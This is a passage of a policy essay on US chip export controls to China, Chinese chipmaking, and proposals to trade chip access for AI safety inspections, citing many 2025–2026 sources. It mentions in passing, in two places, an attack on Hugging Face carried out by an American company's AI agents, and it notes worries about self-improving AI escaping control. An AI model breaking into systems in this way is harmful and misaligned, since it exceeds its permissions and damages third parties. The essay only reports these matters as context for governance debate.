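Lithography, which prints the circuits onto the wafer, is the problem that will take longer to solve. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, and each pass adds cost and chances for error. The Asia Society essay cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many working chips. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much. An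 industry analyst quoted by Global Times, the party newspaper, says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck, although the newspaper has reason to play the problem down.

SMIC's total capacity can be a misleading guide to its ability to produce AI chips. The company reported capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September, but that includes simple chips for cars and household appliances. If SemiAnalysis' forecast for advanced production was right, only about an eighth of that capacity can make AI processors.

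Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese factories expand towards 2030. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. After that, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030. If the controls create an independent supply of good AI chips, they will probably do so in the 2030s.

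### Beijing's response to the H20 and the H200

Washington has twice reopened sales, which offers a test of whether looser controls slow China's shift to domestic chips. In 2024, when the H20 was legal, Nvidia sold a million of them in China while Huawei sold 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to MERICS's *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*. Nvidia's hold on most of the market did not stop Huawei from planning to double its output to 400,000 AI chips in 2025.

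After Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales to China again, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. China's cyber regulator alleged that it had backdoors, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. Brookings published its argument for selling chips to China the same month.

The H200 was a better test because it is a far stronger chip and closely fits the Brookings recommendation, being highly capable but not Nvidia's best. The United States set strict conditions. Nvidia could ship China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the American government took a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including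 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing let in only a small number of H200s. The Information reported in July that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November while Beijing withheld permission for large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

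Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $31,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2025, that would be about 77,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had been running Nvidia since Huang resigned five days earlier, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason. Beijing's limits, the scandal around Huang and the remote access rule that BIS had issued the day before could each explain the halt, so it is weak evidence about Chinese policy. The chips left in Hong Kong are much better evidence, since American licence policy allowed their sale and buyers wanted them.

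Those buyers were willing to pay a lot. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the server, or about three times what Huawei asks for the 950DT. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export without a licence. At the listed price, the cards would cost over $35 billion, almost three times Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips this year.

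### Whether sales create dependence

Supporters of sales expect Chinese developers to come to depend on American technology, partly because these developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would find it expensive to switch. The grey-market prices suggest that Chinese companies already depend on Nvidia in this way and want to keep using its chips. But the Chinese government decides how many chips they may import, and it has treated their dependence as a problem to solve.

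Beijing loses little progress by refusing the H200s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, each as powerful as an H100, would raise that by about 21 per cent. By the formula used earlier for delays, that gain is worth less than four weeks of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A government that expects a long contest could reasonably accept that delay to protect its chipmakers' market.

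Bresnick describes Chinese policy as a portfolio. Companies use American chips where they need them most, for training and other demanding work, and Chinese chips wherever those will do, while the state pays for new factories. If he is right, American sales fill the gap until Chinese production catches up. The Asia Society essay argues that if Chinese developers had enough Nvidia chips, Huawei could export more of its scarce output. Amodei has also argued that sales would boost China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times.

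Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing distrusts American supply because Washington keeps changing the rules. Nvidia designed the H800 and then the H20 to meet the export limits in force at the time, and lost the right to sell each of them. A Chinese official who watched this would be foolish to rely on the H200. This is a persuasive criticism of past policy, but the same history makes loosening less likely to work, because Chinese officials have no reason to think the next licence will last any longer. Bresnick draws this conclusion and expects Beijing to keep subsidising its chipmakers whatever Washington does.

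Chinese state media broadly agree. In the Global Times report *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) cites industry observers who call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. China benefits if Americans believe this, since it makes the controls look pointless. But the same newspaper quotes a telecom analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch. American policy could therefore still affect how fast China switches, even if it can no longer reverse the process.

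More generous sales might slow Chinese chipmakers a little by lowering their prices and profits, but Beijing has shown that it will limit such sales before they do much damage. The evidence so far comes from about sixteen months of stop-and-start licensing, and it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer written into US law or included in a wider agreement between the two governments.

### Finished chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

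The claim that controls backfire applies mainly to controls on finished chips. When Washington blocks H200 sales to China, it removes a competitor to Huawei, but blocking HBM or lithography machines deprives Huawei and SMIC of products they need. The table compares the effects.

| What Washington blocks | Effect on Chinese AI developers | Effect on Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Less computing power at once | More customers and higher prices |
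| High-bandwidth memory | Fewer Chinese AI chips to buy | Lower output until Chinese memory makers catch up |
| Chipmaking equipment | Little at first, more as old chips wear out | Higher costs and more defects, though Chinese toolmakers gain customers |

A critic can therefore oppose the ban on finished chips and still support the ban on equipment, and anyone who mainly fears Chinese self-sufficiency has good reason to do both. The Trump administration has come close to this position. It was allowing sales of the H200 in June 2026 when Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also treats stopping chip smuggling and preventing Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC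 as separate goals, and it expects controls to slow China at best on both.

Triolo's wish to lift the controls on memory chips is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls backfire. Huawei's biggest shortage is memory, so allowing its sale to China would increase the output of Chinese AI chips faster than almost anything else Washington could do. Lifting the controls would make sense for someone who wants to end the dispute over chips, but it would not help keep China dependent on American chips.

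Equipment controls can backfire too. Beijing has told Chinese chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers, according to Bresnick, and the Chinese company NAURA already sells machines for etching circuits and depositing thin layers of material. Foreign lithography machines have been much harder to replace. The controls also rely on allies, because some leading toolmakers, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, are Dutch or Japanese. Kilcrease's *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) reports that the Netherlands and Japan restricted their exports in 2023 but never matched every American rule, such as the one that stops American citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories.

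### What self-sufficiency means for safety advocates

People who want the United States to win the AI race fear Chinese self-sufficiency in chips because it would reduce American sales and strengthen a rival. For safety advocates, it would also remove the tool many of their plans depend on. If China could make all the chips it wanted, nobody abroad could slow its developers by refusing to sell to them, and a cap on computing power would hold in China only as long as Beijing chose to enforce it.

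Chips would also be harder to count, because foreign suppliers' records would miss the ones China made itself, and outsiders already know too little. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a large part of which come from Chinese companies, has a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Lutnick's figure for Chinese production and the report that contradicted it differ by a factor of more than three. If inspectors had to rely on estimates like these, China could hide hundreds of thousands of chips within the margin of error.

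How much this should worry a safety advocate depends on when dangerous AI arrives. An advocate who expects it before 2030 may accept a Chinese chip industry that becomes independent in 2032, because the controls will already have slowed China during the years that mattered. One who expects it in the 2040s should care much more about keeping the supply chain narrow, and has less reason to risk that to delay China by a few months now.

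The evidence suggests that controls on memory and chipmaking equipment preserve the chokepoint better than controls on finished chips. Safety advocates who want an agreement could combine tight equipment rules with sales of finished chips to sites that inspectors can visit, which is roughly the form of MIRI's draft treaty. Chinese developers would get more computing power, however, and the H200s stuck in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing might not want the chips even on easier terms.

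## Trading controls for an AI agreement

The United States could use its chip controls to bargain by allowing sales only to sites that inspectors could visit. China would get computing power, and the United States could check what Chinese developers did with it. Chip controls suit such a deal because a government can loosen them gradually and tighten them again. People who want a deal disagree mainly about who should move first, while others want to keep chips out of AI talks altogether.

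### Relax first, verify first, or keep them apart

Triolo would have the United States loosen its chip controls first, perhaps those on inference chips, to build confidence. In The Cairo Review he points out that the American and Chinese governments have previously reached agreements on nuclear testing and proliferation. The case for loosening controls first is that Chinese officials will suspect any safety proposal from a government that is withholding chips. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

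Washington would give up little by making Triolo's gesture. The million H20s that Nvidia sold in China in 2024 have the same combined TPP as about 150,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power. By the formula used earlier for delays, that is worth about a week of progress at g = 15, though TPP understates the H20's usefulness for inference because the chip has ample memory.

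But Beijing may not value such a small gesture. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, though that was a poor test of Triolo's idea, because Washington had blocked the chip a few months earlier and then asked for a share of the revenue. To build trust, a gesture would probably need to come without a fee and with some assurance that it would last.

Others would require China to accept verification before it got more chips. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan take this view in *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expected the next Trump–Xi summit to disappoint the heads of AI labs who had called for a coordinated slowdown. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust.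 Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese researchers, think verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

Under this order, China would have to open its data centres before it receives anything. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Beijing may see proposals to declare computing power and pause training as covert containment, and it is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control needs. The article compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will accept checks only once it has nearly caught up, when it will need American chips less.

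Verifying first also takes time. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering on chips is at least five years from wide use, and by then Chinese factories may be making many more AI chips. The best tools for checking might therefore become available just as looser controls were losing their value to China, and a deal before then would have to rely on inspectors and billing records.

The remaining option is to cooperate on AI risks without negotiating over the controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to exchange technical methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable AI, and to leave export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. The commentary in The Korea Times similarly argues that nobody should use existential risks as bargaining chips.

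The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country advances on its own track, because binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. China is already doing some of this. Its monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by the Korea Times. But only five of China's ten leading developers published any safety test results with a release over the past year.

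McGuire also wants to keep the two subjects separate, but for a harsher reason. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he proposes a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure from export controls, hoping the pressure will change Beijing's calculations. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. Nine months later they had agreed to set up a hotline and partially ban nuclear tests. China has never been through such a crisis. The closest event in AI was the attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's agents broke into another American company.

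Negotiators can keep chips out of talks about a hotline or an exchange of testing methods. That would be much harder in talks about a limit on training, because the limit would apply to the use of chips and inspectors would have to count them. If Chinese officials let foreigners count Huawei's chips, they would almost certainly ask why China could not buy Nvidia's.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

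*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for making access to chips conditional. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, borrows from two nuclear institutions. The IAEA sets safeguards and inspects nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which followed about a decade later, restricts its members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not comply with those safeguards.

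Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, with a role like the IAEA's, and a Secure Chips Agreement, with a role like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

Members would also have to regulate their own AI developers to the agency's standards. A developer might have to notify its government before a very large training run, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. Governments would track the advanced chips on their territory and could not use them for training runs that the agreement prohibited as too risky.

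In return, members could buy as many advanced chips as they wanted, including each new generation. They would also know that competitors in other member countries followed similar rules. Without the agreement, a country could attract developers by having no rules, as tax havens attract companies. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven".

A country outside the agreement could not accumulate enough advanced chips to train a leading model. It could still buy ordinary chips, and Belfield, Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. If the country later met the agreement's standards, members could reconsider its exclusion.

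Belfield thinks exclusion would hurt because nobody can stockpile chips that do not exist yet. If a country could get no new chips while the leader's hardware grew fivefold a year, and the country's methods improved as fast as the leader's, then at g = 15 it would fall about seven months further behind each year. China would fall behind more slowly because it makes some of its own chips.

The plan has four phases:

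1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a register. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.
2. Sellers keep a paper trail for each chip, and auditors check a random sample. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Members require security features in new chips, such as location checks, limits on links between chips, or remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops without regular approval.
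4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that don't take part in the agency.

Remote enforcement would let members of the agreement disable chips after delivery, which a register of chips cannot do. But China's regulator has accused Nvidia of installing this kind of kill switch, so a rule meant to make sales to China safe could lead Beijing not to buy the chips.

The United States and its allies could complete the first three phases without China. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China too, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of spying. Building the institutions could take decades. The IAEA did not agree on its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

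Unlike the current controls, Belfield's plan would let Beijing earn better access to chips by regulating Chinese AI more strictly. MIRI's draft treaty would also let only members buy chips, but it would stop them from training more powerful models, which Belfield's plan would allow under supervision.

Amodei's 2024 essay proposed a far more demanding exchange. A coalition of democracies would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy, until its worst adversaries preferred to give up competing. Triolo thinks anyone who expects China to accept those terms is in for "a rude awakening". Accepting safeguards would be a much smaller concession, though still a considerable one for a government that dislikes foreign inspectors.

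Belfield anticipates the complaint that the NPT divides the world into countries allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Another worry is that India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Refusing to sell a product works only while the buyer cannot make it, and China already makes AI chips. Belfield considered Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away, and the memory shortage still supports that view.

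In 2024, Belfield could not have known how Beijing would respond to the H200. Chinese officials have kept out most of the chips that Chinese companies want to buy, and would probably value high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines more. But China could keep using the machines after a deal collapsed. The United States can therefore safely offer finished chips, which Beijing does not much want, but not the machines.

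### What the controls have bought

Washington showed that it would trade away an export control when it suspended the affiliates rule in its 2025 trade deal with China. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists other American concessions in the deal, including suspended tariffs and a delay to measures against Chinese shipbuilding. The Chinese commitments in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) include halting the flow of fentanyl ingredients, freeing up exports of rare earths and ending retaliation against American chip companies.

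None of these commitments concerned AI safety, and most are easier to check than an AI agreement would be. A magnet manufacturer knows within weeks whether its rare earths have arrived, but it can't tell whether a laboratory in Hangzhou has cut short a training run. Washington also gave up a rule it had just issued, a precedent that may encourage both governments to invent new restrictions to trade away.

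According to CNAS (2026), the Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the three months to October would have yielded about $600 million if the charge applied to the full price. The conditions covered matters such as the number of chips and laboratory tests of the hardware, but did not require Chinese buyers to test their models or limit their training. If chips are a reward for accepting safeguards, Washington exchanged some of that reward for revenue.

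The administration also used restraint as a concession. According to the NCAFP (2026), a foreign policy committee with a working group on China, Trump held back new export controls during the spring détente and delayed shows of support for Taiwan that would annoy Xi. The remote-access rule ended that restraint in November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

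Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They made some progress on AI each time, but the two governments described it differently.

After the May summit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that Beijing and Washington would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) points out that Washington issued no parallel statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit as a set of historic deals and promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) concludes from the two accounts that the governments meant different things by stability.

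Bessent did discuss AI in a CNBC interview at the time. According to ClawdBytes' automated summary, *US-China talks to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of* (2026), he described work on a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors and claimed that the talks were possible only because America was in the lead.

A Townhall essay (2026) similarly blames the failure of the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, on a lack of American leverage. By then the chip controls had been in force for 19 months, so they evidently did not provide enough leverage on their own. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a simpler cause, that the delegations lacked the right mix of senior officials and technical experts.

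In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The American account announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account described continuing a dialogue on AI, jointly preventing its "misuse and abuse", and keeping it under human control. Neither plan included enforcement or verification.

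The new dialogue began in time. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to Sputnik's 11 November report that Bessent had announced the launch.

The presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result in two ways the next day. He first told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement as meaning that nobody should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The second version is much narrower, because an army could satisfy it while letting software choose individual targets after an officer had ordered the attack. Even so, it goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

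The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report on the summit, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails". He wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

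American accounts of the November agreement include no concession on chips, and in practice Washington is keeping chips out of the AI talks. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that Trump had taken "a very firm line", according to The Straits Times. Bessent treated human control of weapons as separate from competition, and added that the United States "must stay ahead".

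Beijing has not fully accepted the separation, since its Commerce Ministry complained that the remote-access rule departed from the presidents' consensus. But it still held the summit and discussed AI there. Talks with modest aims can therefore continue despite at least one new chip control. Talks about limiting AI development may not, because Beijing would be giving up something it valued.

### Objections to a trade

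Some people think a government should never bargain away security controls. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* says chip sales to China trade America's hard-earned advantage for short-term gains, and calls for a ban on them. The objection is persuasive against allowing H200 sales in return for a share of the proceeds, because a government that believes a chip endangers its soldiers should not accept $600 million to allow its sale.

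It is less persuasive against trading chips for safeguards. If the aim is to prevent dangerous AI in China, effective inspections could be worth more than a few months' delay. But people who mainly want American dominance would lose from the trade, because no Chinese promise about safety would make up for a smaller lead.

The chip provisions in the defence bill could make the trade harder, because a president who wanted to exchange chips for inspections might have to persuade Congress as well as Xi. But Beijing might trust a concession more if Congress had approved it.

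Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects instead that chips are a weaker chokepoint than Washington believes, because smugglers get around the controls, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and countries gain more and more from using smaller models across their economies. The commentary says little about negotiation. If American control over chips is weakening, that is a reason to trade it soon, while it still has value.

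Chatham House's complaint about Washington's inconsistency is a stronger argument against a trade, because Chinese negotiators have little reason to make a lasting concession for chip access that may end within a year. Chatham House would rather combine several controls, such as training thresholds, limits on who can query a model and how often, and identity checks for cloud customers. Washington could offer to ease those too, but the same inconsistency would weaken the offer.

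Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would help Chinese companies cheat. Because China is behind, they say, it gains from anything that slows the leader. Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They recommend that the United States deny China chips, cloud computing, software and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible.

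Dodge and Hochberg's prediction of cheating is a good reason to insist on inspections before handing over chips. But they also think inspections cannot work, because computing time, unlike missiles, leaves nothing to count. That argument, which comes from a section they disclose the AI model Claude largely wrote, is too sweeping. Inspectors can count chips at a declared site and check how the owner used them, although they might miss a hidden site with a thousand chips. Their preferred alternative has the same weakness, since their own examples of smuggling and rented chips show that Washington struggles to track its exports.

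Their argument about motives is stronger. If each government cares only about its position relative to the other, no exchange of chips for inspections can satisfy both, because any trade that helps one hurts the other. A deal becomes possible if both governments also fear something that would harm them equally, such as losing control of an AI system. The Center for American Progress (2026) wanted the autumn talks to focus on that danger because governments can cooperate out of mutual self-interest even when they do not trust each other.

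The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which advises talking but signing nothing, adds that a country can also leave a treaty legally, as Japan did in the 1930s when it withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty and built the warships it wanted. Trading chips offers some protection against this, because the seller can deliver them in instalments. If the two governments released the 600,000 H200s now in Hong Kong in six lots, each after a successful round of inspections, one lot would raise China's computing power by less than 4 per cent. If China left after the first lot, it would have gained about five days of progress at g = 15. But all six lots would give China less than four weeks of progress, which limits what Washington could ask for in return, because Beijing would not accept a limit on frontier training for a gain that small.

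## Common ground and the beliefs that divide the camps

Few people in either camp would be satisfied with trading chips for inspections, but much of what both want doesn't depend on chips. Safety advocates and advocates of restraint both ask for US–China talks on advanced AI, a place for Chinese organisations in safety testing, and joint research. Many in both camps also want politicians to stop claiming that one country can win. The camps disagree about chip controls mostly because they have different beliefs about how soon superintelligence might arrive, which danger is worst, and who has the right to decide.

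### What both camps ask for

Paul Triolo wants a permanent channel for the two governments to discuss human-level AI. His co-author, Alvin Graylin, makes more practical suggestions in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He wants hotlines that both sides will answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an act of the other state, and he wants each government to warn the other when it finds security holes in the other's banks or power grid. On the safety side, Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI ends with a deal between democratic and authoritarian governments. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement to slow down could start with just the United States and China.

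Triolo would bring Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum and the network of government safety institutes that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit. Safety researchers tried something similar in 2025, when Max Tegmark organised a meeting in Singapore of Chinese academics and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and several national safety institutes. It led to a joint paper on research priorities. Triolo describes OpenAI, Anthropic and RAND as major supporters of compute governance, so supporting chip controls did not keep them away. But no leading Chinese AI company attended. In The Cairo Review, Triolo adds that American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend international AI conferences.

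For joint research, Graylin suggests a shared list of dangerous genetic sequences that DNA and protein synthesis machines would be blocked from making. Nearly all of these machines come from China or the United States, he says, so the two governments could cover most of the world. He also proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would build one very capable model together instead of duplicating each other's work. That would reduce the demand for chips. However, MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it would probably see a joint effort to build a more powerful model as the danger it is trying to prevent.

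Both camps also include people who think nobody can win. Graylin and Triolo's 2025 article is titled *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. *Contain and Verify*, an essay on the safety forum LessWrong, reaches a similar view, predicting that the conditions for a lasting victory would also help the two countries call off the race. Amodei is the main exception, since he wants both an agreement and as large a lead as possible.

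### "Pacing the Frontier"

The broadest agreement so far came in July 2026. A week after OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI.

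According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories are not yet asking anyone to slow down. They disagree about whether anyone should. One signatory at OpenAI opposes stopping and looks forward to people living alongside many superintelligences. Another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

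Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. On the evening of its release, the signatories included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, of which 267 are anonymous.

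The statement mentions neither chips nor China, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. Supporters and opponents of a ban on chip sales to China can both support better tools for slowing down. They would probably disagree once the tools existed, because a limit on training has to cover both Chinese and American chips, and Beijing would want something in return.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement is too mild. It begins with AI's potential to make the future better, but he would begin with experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation, which range from 2 per cent to more than 90. He argues that officials would close a bridge if engineers disagreed that much about its safety. He also doubts that security measures and oversight, two of the statement's reasons for buying time, could contain a machine that improves itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies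 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the statement was deliberately vague, and that this was necessary to get so many signatures.

Other appeals are stronger. In a September letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to work together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, demanded a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

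### The objection to calling it a race

Critics of race rhetoric argue that it misrepresents China. Transformer's article, based on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led race would require.

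The same article gives an example of how the rhetoric began. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch.

Race rhetoric can also weaken the Chinese officials and researchers whose help safety advocates need. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of America's new AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but the effect is easy to believe, since American opponents of safety laws similarly cite competition with China.

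Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists heard a similar account of China from an unnamed Chinese AI expert in Tokyo. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies competing to sell useful products, especially robots, while interest in human-level AI has little influence on party policy. Kulacki also concludes that American restrictions since 1989 have failed to slow Chinese technology. That conclusion is too strong, because he admits that nobody can know how China would have developed without them, and the chip controls have probably delayed Chinese models by at least a month.

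Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, make the argument with game theory. They define a race as a contest for a prize that only one side can enjoy and that neither can stop the other from reaching. AI models are nearly the opposite of such a prize, since OpenAI can refuse to serve Chinese users and anyone can run DeepSeek's models without leaving less for others.

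They prefer to describe AI competition as a stag hunt, an idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If everyone hunts the stag, nobody gains by leaving, and if everyone hunts rabbits, nobody gains by going after the stag alone. Both outcomes are stable, but the stag is better for everyone. Suppose there are two hunters, a share of the stag is worth 10 and a rabbit is worth 4. Each should hunt the stag if he thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to join him.

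Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, from the safety camp, describe a trust dilemma with the same structure, but they have war and loss of control in mind, whereas Babic and Wong mostly think of trade and shared benefits. The stag hunt fits military power less well, because a government values that power partly for having more of it than its rival. A government that cared only about being stronger than its rival would see no shared gain from cooperating.

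Graylin's best evidence that China isn't racing is the Chinese government's refusal of Nvidia's H200, which Chinese companies wanted. He argues that a government trying to reach human-level AI as fast as possible would have bought a chip perhaps twice as good as Huawei's. But one would also expect a refusal from a government that was preparing for a longer race and wanted its own chip industry first.

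### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Mark MacCarthy, who wants to keep export controls out of AI talks, gives a different reason to loosen them in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). He argues that the toughest controls made sense only if superintelligence was a few years away and needed the best chips, because briefly delaying China could then have given the United States a permanent advantage. But in February 2026 he thought AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. If so, the controls mainly cost American companies sales and helped their Chinese competitors.

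MacCarthy takes the question from Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, whose Foreign Affairs essay is reprinted in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether superintelligence is within reach, whether catching up with a breakthrough is hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds. The table shows what Sullivan and Feldman recommend in each, with a blank where they give no clear advice.

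| World | Superintelligence within reach | Catching up | China racing | Chip controls | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | As tight as Washington can enforce | A joint deal is plausible but fragile |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect American computing power | America could do it alone |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Buy time, unless China has good chips of its own | A joint deal is more likely to work |
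| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | | More attractive, but risky |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Still valuable | |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | | Room to concentrate on safety |
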